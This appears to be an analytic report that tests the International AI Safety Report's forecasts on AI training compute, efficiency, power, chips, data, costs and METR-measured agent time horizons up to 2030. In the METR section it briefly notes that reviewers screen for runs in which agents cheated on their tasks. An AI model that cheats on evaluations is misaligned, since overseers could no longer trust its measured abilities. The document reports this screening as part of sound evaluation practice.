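Earlier versions of GPT each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. That is about a million times what GPT-2 used. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

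In 2024, Meta released eight Llama 3 models within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They differed mainly in scale, so tmychow could use them to estimate how much a tenfold increase in pre-training should help. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that estimate predicted, so its performance was consistent with scaling laws. But Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, was better at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI thinks OpenAI regarded this as "a big disaster".

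Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the best explanation of OpenAI's next decision. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training achieves as much as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training did before.

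OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt a huge number of tasks, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more good training tasks. It was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. The quickest way to a better product was to give a smaller model as much post-training as the company could manage.

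The size of a training run has become a weaker guide to the ability of the resulting model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. The model with the largest known training run was often not the most capable. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller competitors.

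The size of the final run also leaves out the compute used for experiments, which according to Epoch AI was most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. It is also unclear what belongs in the final run. If a large model writes the training examples for a small one, the large model's compute arguably counts too.

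Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and further increases then add substantially to the total. Grok 4 fits this well, since xAI reported using reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training ten months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. That seems likely for Astra, but the July figures aren't enough to confirm it.

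### More efficient methods

The 2026 edition estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. That estimate comes from a study published in 2024, so it can't confirm the efficiency half of the projection. Newer models provide a better test.

DeepSeek used 2.7 million chip-hours to train V3's base model. If each chip achieved a third of its top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that came to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. R1, which DeepSeek built on that base model with little extra compute, was far ahead of GPT-4 in mathematics. Efficiency had therefore improved at least sixfold by January 2025, less than two years after GPT-4. The true gain was probably larger, because R1 was much better than GPT-4. The main weakness of this comparison is that the estimate of GPT-4's compute is uncertain.

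The efficiency half of the projection is *borne out*, and for mathematics, programming and other work that benefits from reasoning, it is probably *overtaken*. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold saving to reasoning methods, which is half the projected maximum of 20-fold before other improvements are counted. Combined with a sixfold gain in pre-training, it would make a 60-fold gain, three times the maximum.

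The interim report presented the compute and efficiency projections together because a developer benefits from both at once. Using 40 times the compute with methods 3 times as efficient is equivalent to using 120 times the compute with the old methods, and the upper ends of the two ranges combine to 2,000 times. If xAI's methods improved at the usual rate of 3 times a year, they were about 13 times as efficient in July 2025 as the methods of GPT-4's time. Grok 4, with 25 times GPT-4's compute, would then have had the equivalent of about 325 times GPT-4's compute. That was within the combined range 17 months before the end of 2026.

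## Whether the growth of compute can last until 2030

Developers cannot increase training compute four- or fivefold a year forever. At that rate, a single training run would eventually need more electricity than a large city uses, more chips than factories make, more text than the internet holds and more money than any company has. All three large reports discuss these limits.

| Limit | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
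|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | AI to use at least 70 TWh in 2026; one 960 MW site could support a run about 100 times GPT-4's | Largest runs of 2030 to need 1 to 5 GW | No fundamental bottleneck expected until around 2030 |
| Chips | New factories take three to five years | Enough by 2030 for a run 100,000 times GPT-4's | No fundamental bottleneck expected until around 2030 |
| Training data | Shortage of good online text possible by 2030 | Probably enough until 2030, very uncertain afterwards | Experts disagree, especially about the years after 2030 |
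| Money | Large companies have the cash to scale runs 100 to 1,000 times | Unclear whether returns would justify the cost | About $500 million per run now, $1 billion to $10 billion next |

The interim report described the obstacles without estimating when they would stop the growth. Epoch AI then published a study that quantified the limits, and both later editions rely on it. The January 2025 edition called growth at current rates "likely feasible" until 2030 and said the pace would probably become infeasible after that.

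### How Epoch AI estimated the limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) starts from the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If they kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP after six years. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The researchers then looked at whether the world could supply such a run. For each resource, they estimated how much would exist by 2030, what share one company could put into a single run, and how many FLOP that share would provide. They assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer gets 10% to 40% of the available chips and power. Many of the inputs were guesses, so the researchers gave each one a low, middle and high value and had a computer draw random combinations. They also linked some of the inputs,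 because heavy investment in chips would probably come with heavy investment in power.

| Limit | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
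| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. The last row concerns the time that chips need to exchange results. Training must finish one batch of data before starting the next, so there is a limit to how much can be done in a few months, however many chips a company owns. Epoch AI did not expect this limit to constrain training before 2030.

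Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electricity would be the first limit, followed by chips. But the lower ends of its ranges for power, chips and data are all below that figure. The study makes a good case that the trend can continue to 2030, though there is a real chance that it will stop earlier.

The conclusion is less sensitive to errors in the estimates than it looks, because compute grows exponentially. At fourfold growth a year, a supply half as large as expected ends the trend only about six months sooner, and a supply one-tenth as large ends it about 20 months sooner. Large errors would therefore still leave several years of growth, though they could easily move the end from 2030 to 2028.

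### Electricity

Chips in a training run have to work together closely, so the power has to reach one site or a few well-connected ones, and the national total matters less. Bengio cited a projection that AI would use at least 70 terawatt-hours (TWh) worldwide in 2026, about as much as Austria or Finland. Spread evenly over the year, that is 8 gigawatts (GW), about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. The United States produces about 477 GW on average, so it could easily supply 8 GW if the demand were not concentrated in a few places.

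The 70 TWh projection is still *unresolved* because the year is not over. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* estimates the capacity of AI data centres in the United States at 5 GW and assumes this is half the world's total. A world total of 10 GW would use 88 TWh in a year at full power, or 53 TWh if data centres ran at 60% of capacity, the average that one large Virginia utility reports. Companies have added a lot of capacity since that estimate, so the projection looks about right or slightly low.

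The 960 MW site in the interim report appears to be Amazon's data centre next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The site shows that a contract for power does not guarantee its supply. Two utilities challenged the deal because they thought Amazon would avoid its share of the cost of the grid, and they wanted to cap the supply at 300 MW.

Other companies have since built sites of that size. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. If Bengio's estimate is right, a site like this can support a run with about 100 times GPT-4's compute, the top of the range he projected for the end of 2026. Power at a single site would therefore no longer prevent that projection from coming true.

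The trend requires much more power by 2030. Epoch AI calculated the amount from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts when cooling and other equipment are included, so the whole cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but three changes would reduce the power it needs:

- Chips should do about four times as much work per watt by 2030.
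- Training with less precise numbers, 8 bits instead of 16, should save another factor of two.
- Runs should last about three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days.

Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or 6 GW.

The researchers based their estimate of the power supply on US data centre capacity, which they expected to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would take 60 GW of the total, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for one training run.

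So the central estimates were 8 GW of supply and 6 GW of demand, a fairly thin margin. The January 2025 edition gives 1 to 5 GW as the power needed for the largest runs of 2030, but in Epoch AI's study that is the range a single campus could supply, and the demand is higher. Later estimates of demand are higher still. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. Another Epoch AI paper, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projects that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW if trends continue.

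A company that can't get enough power at one site can split a training run across several. Each site processes its own part of a batch, and the sites then exchange their updates to the model. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. Even if a fibre-optic loop of 11,000 km connected the sites, the updates would take only about 0.11 seconds to travel around it, which would allow about 240 million exchanges in 300 days. That is enough for a run far larger than any company could power. The connections would also need much more capacity than a single current switch provides, but companies can add more fibre, which is cheap compared with the chips.

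Companies can also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power for a cluster would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips could probably afford the power too. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but expanding the grid takes longer. New transmission lines take about 10 years, new power plants in the United States have waited an average of five years for a connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Money alone can't shorten these waits much, which is the best reason to expect electricity to be the first limit companies hit. A company that wants 6 GW in 2030 has to start securing it several years earlier.

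### Chips

The interim report emphasised how long it takes to build a chip factory, but over the next few years advanced packaging and memory are tighter constraints. Manufacturers use advanced packaging to combine each processor with stacks of very fast memory, and in 2024 neither the packaging nor the memory was keeping up with demand. The memory was almost sold out until 2026. The processors themselves would take up only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them for Nvidia, so TSMC had plenty of room to make more.

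Epoch AI expected the output of AI chips to grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and memory. It also expected each new chip to be about 44% faster than the previous year's. On that basis, one developer could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single run by 2030, but the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need only about 20 million. The January 2025 edition says that chip production would allow a run 100,000 times GPT-4's. That is within Epoch AI's range but about twice its central estimate of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, or 45,000 times GPT-4's compute.

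The judgement that chip production would not stop the trend is *borne out* up to late 2026. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If each chip improved by 44% a year, the number of chips must have grown by about 74% a year, which is in the upper half of the forecast range. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as the highest forecast for Nvidia's H100 shipments in all of 2024.

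Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a leading run uses about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity. It projects that this capacity will grow 2.3 times a year and training compute four to five times a year. The share that one run needs would therefore roughly double every year. Starting from 2025, it would pass the 26% or so that Epoch AI's earlier study allowed one run around 2029, when it would reach about 40%. Longer runs would delay this, because they do the same work with fewer chips, but a company that takes a year to train a model can't have the best one for long.

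Compute can keep growing at this rate only while there are resources left to draw on. So far, the largest training runs have grown partly because companies have given them a larger share of the world's chips, and that share cannot rise above 100%.

### Training data

The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the public web contains about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates, or about 30 times as many. Under the scaling laws, developers should increase a model's size in step with its data, so 30 times more data allows about 900 times more compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP. That is less than half of what the trend would require in 2030. If compute grows fourfold each year, developers would have used all of the web's text by about 2029.

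Developers can get more out of their data in several ways. Bengio lists training on the same text more than once, which developers of language models had mostly avoided. One study found that four passes helped about as much as having four times the data, though further passes helped less. Because the model's size can grow with the data, four times as much useful data supports a training run with 16 times the compute. Repeating text only helps developers who aren't already doing it, and some probably are, at least for their best text.

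Developers can also train on images, audio and video. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, which is Epoch AI's central guess, they add more than 400 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the supply. But plausible values range from 2 to 290 tokens, and it is unclear how much a model learns about law or chemistry from video. This uncertainty is the main reason the range for data covers more than three orders of magnitude. Bengio also notes that training on computer code improved performance on language tasks as much as doubling the language data would have, so one type of data can sometimes substitute for another.

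The third possibility is synthetic data, which an existing model writes. Such data is useful only if it is better than the model's normal output. Epoch AI suggests having the model reason step by step, which takes about 10 times the compute per answer and gives results comparable to those of a model trained with 10 times the compute. A developer could then train a new, larger model on those answers. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total but be acceptable if the alternative is to stop scaling. No one had shown that the method works for pre-training a leading model, and errors in the data could accumulate.

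Reasoning models have since made a possible shortage of human text less urgent, because they write much of their own training text. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that compute could continue to grow on this kind of data even if the supply of human text grew much more slowly. The argument is weaker outside mathematics and programming because answers in other subjects are harder to check. If developers run out of human text, their models may improve mainly in subjects where computers can check the answers.

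The interim report's warning about a shortage by 2030 remains *unresolved*, and so does the 2025 edition's more optimistic judgement.

### 125 times or 3,000 times?

The 2026 edition's key points give 125-fold growth in compute by 2030, which is three years of growth at the current rate, while its text gives about 3,000-fold, which is five years.

The gap between 125 and 3,000 is most likely due to a simple mistake in the key points. Limits on growth don't explain a 25-fold difference. The key points mention growth "without hitting hard limits", but Bengio and colleagues also write that compute could keep growing at current rates without fundamental bottlenecks in chips or energy. Three years of growth from 2027 would fit the 125, but the chapter gives no starting year or source for that figure, and Epoch AI's 2024 study, which the chapter cites on the limits, doesn't arrive at it either.

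The larger figure also has a problem. The table shows how large the largest run would be under each growth factor. The 2026 edition says the largest runs have "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Growth by 2030 | Counting from 10^26 FLOP | Counting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times | 1.3 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^28 |
| 1,000 times | 10^29 | 5 × 10^29 |
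| 3,000 times | 3 × 10^29 | 1.5 × 10^30 |

Epoch AI's study judged 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 400 times Grok 4's compute, to be feasible. An increase of 3,000 times would be more than seven times that amount and close to the top of the study's range for electricity. The study tested growth of four times a year, but the 2026 edition used it to support growth of five times a year from a higher starting point. Over five years, the faster rate triples the result.

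Epoch AI's own report, *AI in 2030*, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written. The evidence behind the 2026 edition best supports a figure between 400 and 1,000. The 3,000 figure is too high for planning, particularly as no known training run had used more compute than Grok 4's by July 2026. From then, developers would need to increase compute about sixfold every year to reach 3,000 times Grok 4's by the end of 2030.

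### What a run costs and who pays

Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Spending on training runs has grown about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, $500 million would become $1.25 billion after one year and almost $8 billion after three.

To do the run, a company first needs a cluster, which costs more than the run itself. Both Epoch AI papers on 2030 put the price of a leading cluster at about $200 billion, close to 1% of what the United States produces in a year. A run uses the cluster for only part of its life, so a six-month run on chips that last four years accounts for an eighth of the price, or $25 billion. The company must earn back the rest through other uses, mostly experiments and serving customers.

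The interim report's estimate of what companies can afford was reasonable. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 4,000 times as much compute as the largest run of 2024, but a dollar should buy about eight times as much compute by 2030. The cost would therefore rise about 500-fold, which is within the 100- to 1,000-fold increase that Bengio thought the largest technology companies could pay for from their cash reserves. It is harder to say whether their investors will want them to spend that much.

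Bengio and colleagues present this as a bet on uncertain returns. Many companies are struggling to use AI successfully, and consumers' trust in it is low on average. If revenue disappoints, developers may cut their spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on better methods. On the other hand, the returns could be very large. Epoch AI notes that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so even a 1% share would be worth $600 billion annually. A $200 billion cluster would therefore be a good investment if AI could do a lot of people's work, but this doesn't show that AI will be able to do so before developers have to pay for the cluster.

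The evidence from 2026 favours the optimists. In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that $20 billion of revenue in the first year of a model such as GPT-5 might convince investors to keep investing. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company was earning at a rate of over $40 billion a year. That figure covers all OpenAI's products, and GPT-5 had successors by then, but it comfortably passes Epoch AI's test. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives an even higher rate for Anthropic at the end of July, though it relies on a single unnamed source.

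Spending has grown as well. The 2026 edition gave Meta's plan to spend $65 billion in a year and OpenAI's $500 billion programme as examples of unprecedented investment. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' combined plans 77% above the previous year's. Amazon alone later raised its plan to about $220 billion, more than the estimated price of the leading cluster of 2030. Much of this money pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and serving AI to customers rather than for training, but it shows that companies can raise sums on this scale. Revenue from AI is still far smaller than the spending, and the bet that Bengio and colleagues described has grown but is still unsettled.

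The size of the largest training run also depends on how companies divide their compute. Bengio and colleagues write that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. Epoch AI finds that power demand is split about equally among training, experiments and inference. The two findings are consistent if research and development includes both training and experiments, which together make up about two thirds of power demand.

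That division weakens the 2024 study, which assumed that a company could put 80% of its capacity into one run. If the figure were a third, the best-supplied company would have about 3.3 GW for its largest run instead of 8 GW, which is less than the 6 GW needed to stay on trend. A company can set aside other work for a few months, so the true figure is probably between a third and 80%, but doing this gets harder as more customers use reasoning models.

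### Will growth slow before 2030?

Those who expect a slowdown mostly point to money. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on a forum for AI researchers and enthusiasts, argues that companies can't keep increasing their spending at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Natural text will run out at about the same time. The post concludes that repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. A simple calculation supports that date. If budgets stop growing, compute grows only as chips get cheaper, and if it doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes 20 years. *Slowdown After 2028* also claims that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already had, in which case cheaper post-training would not make up for the slower growth in pre-training compute.

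Toby Ord of the University of Oxford expects the slowdown sooner. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) examined the shift from pre-training to inference compute, and stressed that its effects depend on whether developers use the extra compute to serve customers or to train models inside the company.

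How reasoning models developed gives another reason to expect slower growth. Developers could increase post-training compute very quickly while it was a small part of the total. Once it matches pre-training compute, as it did for Grok 4, it can grow only as fast as the company's overall budget.

By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* sees no single compelling reason for growth to stop by 2030. It considers a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy the most credible causes of a slowdown. If AI companies' revenue continues to triple every year, Epoch AI expects it to exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Google DeepMind, which commissioned the report, is one of the companies that would have to bring in this money, but Epoch AI publishes its assumptions, and revenue figures for 2026 are so far consistent with them.

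The two sides disagree more about how much customers will spend than about physical limits. Epoch AI agrees that growth depends on continued investment, and the forum post allows for a transformative success. If revenue keeps tripling, companies can pay for the power plants and chips, and the grid or the world's chip supply would probably limit growth around 2029 or 2030. If revenue growth falls to, for example, 50% a year, spending has to slow well before companies reach those limits. The judgement that growth can continue until 2030 is *unresolved*, but the case for it is stronger than when Bengio and colleagues made it, because the financial limit, which was the most dependent on events, has loosened the most.

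## AI agents and the length of task they complete

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues projected compute and also forecast the length of task that AI agents would be able to complete. If the trend continued, agents would finish software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and projects lasting days by the end of the decade.

### What an agent adds to a model

On its own, a language model answers once and stops. A developer turns it into an agent by putting it inside a program that runs it repeatedly. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop. The program sends the model the request and a list of tools it may use, such as a command line, a file editor and a web browser. The model writes a short plan and one command. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model, which writes the next command. This continues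 until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the program also needs memory, such as a file where the model keeps notes on what it has tried. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Manus, a popular agent that searches the web, writes software and makes purchases online.

The loop is useful mainly because the agent can see the results of its actions. It can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again, which a model that writes code in one go can't do. But a longer loop also lets an early mistake affect more of the work. An agent that misreads the fault in its third step may spend the next fifty repairing the wrong thing.

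Even two similar kinds of scaffolding can give different results. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. Under the old software GPT-4o completed half of the tasks that took people about nine minutes, but under Inspect it reached that success rate only on six-minute tasks. For o3 the task length fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR had tried to give the models equivalent set-ups, so these differences are a reasonable minimum for how much scaffolding can matter.

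### Agents in each edition

The interim report of May 2024 treated agents mainly as a risk factor. It discussed them as an early development in its section on technical causes of risk, because people have fewer chances to catch an error when a system acts with little supervision. By January 2025 agents were attracting wide investment, but that month's report listed multi-day projects without help among the things AI could not do, and the 2026 report kept them on that list.

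The first large gain appeared in the October 2025 update, which reported that between January and August the length of software tasks that the best systems completed half of the time had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. The February 2026 report described agents as "increasingly able to do useful work" and noted that companies were using them for research, customer service and robot control. The same chapter called reliable automation of long or complex tasks infeasible "for now", because agents lose track of their progress as tasks get longer.

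The judgements made in 2024 and January 2025 had proved correct by the next edition. The 2026 judgements are harder to assess because they depend on measurements of task length that changed a great deal during the year.

### How METR measures task length

The measurements come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared with one another, so they couldn't show a single trend from the models of 2019 to those of 2025. Kwa and colleagues at METR put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time each takes a person.

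The study began with 170 tasks from three collections. The easiest were 66 single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The hardest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Tasks in between included training a simple classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes.

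METR then paid people to do most of the tasks. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes these people as professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

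Next, an agent attempts each task six times, and software and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the chance of success at any task length, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. Doing many short tasks does not give an agent a longer horizon, since METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Long tasks in METR's sense are hard to split up, such as finding a fault in a complicated system where each repair brings up a new problem.

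The approach works because the time a person needs for a task is a good predictor of whether an agent will succeed at it. METR's summary, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), suggests one reason is that agents seem to fail at stringing many steps together more often than they lack the skill for a single step.

### Why the 50% and 80% horizons are so far apart

When METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The difference comes from the shape of METR's logistic curve, in which the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. The odds are 4 at the 80% horizon and 1 at the 50% horizon. Going from 25 minutes to 137 is about two and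 a half doublings, so the odds fall by a factor of about 1.76 with each doubling. The odds at *t* minutes are therefore (137/*t*)^0.815.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, because length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. If the odds of success fell tenfold with each doubling of task length, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half, longer than it actually is. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects how many tasks of that length the agent can do more than how its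 results vary between attempts at the same task.

A shallow curve also means that the horizon is much shorter at high reliability. Extending GPT-5's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could completely change the result.

The two horizons can also move separately. Four months after GPT-5, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure was more than double GPT-5's, while the second had barely changed. METR says the two horizons have very similar long-run trends, which is true over several years, but those trends could not show in December 2025 whether agents had become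 more dependable.

### Which model the 2026 edition described

In one place, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 states that the best systems succeed 50% of the time on tasks of "just over two hours" and 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. In other places it gives 2.5 hours and 30 minutes. The first pair of figures matches GPT-5, so the report's capability chapter mostly describes a model that was six months old at publication.

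| Model | Added to METR's page | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, enlarged set | Uncertainty range, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
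| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | At least 16 h | – |

METR published the result for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, just after the edition's writing cut-off, and the enlarged set on 29 January, five days before the edition came out. On publication day, the best available 50% figure was 5 hours 20 minutes, more than twice the one in the report. Including it would have required reopening the chapter. But METR had listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at nearly three hours on 19 November, before the cut-off.

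The 80% figure was much less out of date. On the original tasks it had risen from 25 minutes to 27, so "about half an hour" still fairly described the best agents in early February, and the report was right to lead with it. The stricter standard also turned out to be easier to follow later in the year.

### How fast the horizon is growing

The 2026 edition's projection assumes that task length keeps doubling every seven months, as it had on average since 2019. At that pace, an 80% horizon of 30 minutes in late 2025 would reach four hours in the summer of 2027 and about 70 hours, nearly nine working days, at the start of 2030. The projections of "hours by 2027–2028" and "days by the end of the decade" are consistent with this pace, though the second is cautious.

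METR's January release showed how much the rate depends on the starting year.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The seven-month average doubling time is correct, but it combines a slow early period with a fast recent one. Growth since 2024 was about twice as fast, even on the original tasks. Forecasts depend on whether that pace will continue or was a temporary burst, perhaps from the arrival of reasoning models. The report uses the long-run average and does not discuss the faster recent pace.

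The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, measured progress since 2023 was about 20% faster, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

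In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops the fitted curve from becoming too steep. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the effect at up to 20% for recent models. The time horizon of Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours. The change is smaller than the uncertainty in any single figure and makes little difference to the trend.

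The best check on the projection is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. At the projected rate, a time horizon of 30 minutes in November 2025 should have grown to about 54 minutes by then. The energy analyst and author Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview at four hours. The enlarged task set accounts for some of the difference, but if it raised the 80% horizon as much as it raised GPT-5's 50% horizon, the projection would still give less than an hour and a half. Even if the true figure were nearer to three hours, it would be twice the adjusted projection.

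METR published its next measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably the length at a 50% success rate, like METR's other headline results. Both figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier data. If Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes doubled every 3.6 months for nine months, it would reach about 30 hours, compared with 13 hours if it doubled every seven months.

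Progress has *overtaken* both the projected seven-month doubling and the forecast of tasks lasting hours by 2027 or 2028. Agents completed hours-long tasks in the first half of 2026 at the 80% standard the report had set. The forecast of days-long tasks by 2030 is *unresolved*, since no known result at the 80% standard is that long. Two more doublings from Mythos Preview's four hours would make 16 hours, or two working days. That would take about seven months at the recent pace and 14 at the old one, so the report's date looks several years too late.

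### When the tasks run out

METR can place a model on the scale only if the model fails some tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, many curves fit the results about equally well, and they cross 50% success at very different task lengths.

This had started to happen by February 2026. METR's set then had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member. The uncertainty range for the length of task the model could complete ran from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee thought nobody could tell whether that winter's apparent speed-up was real.

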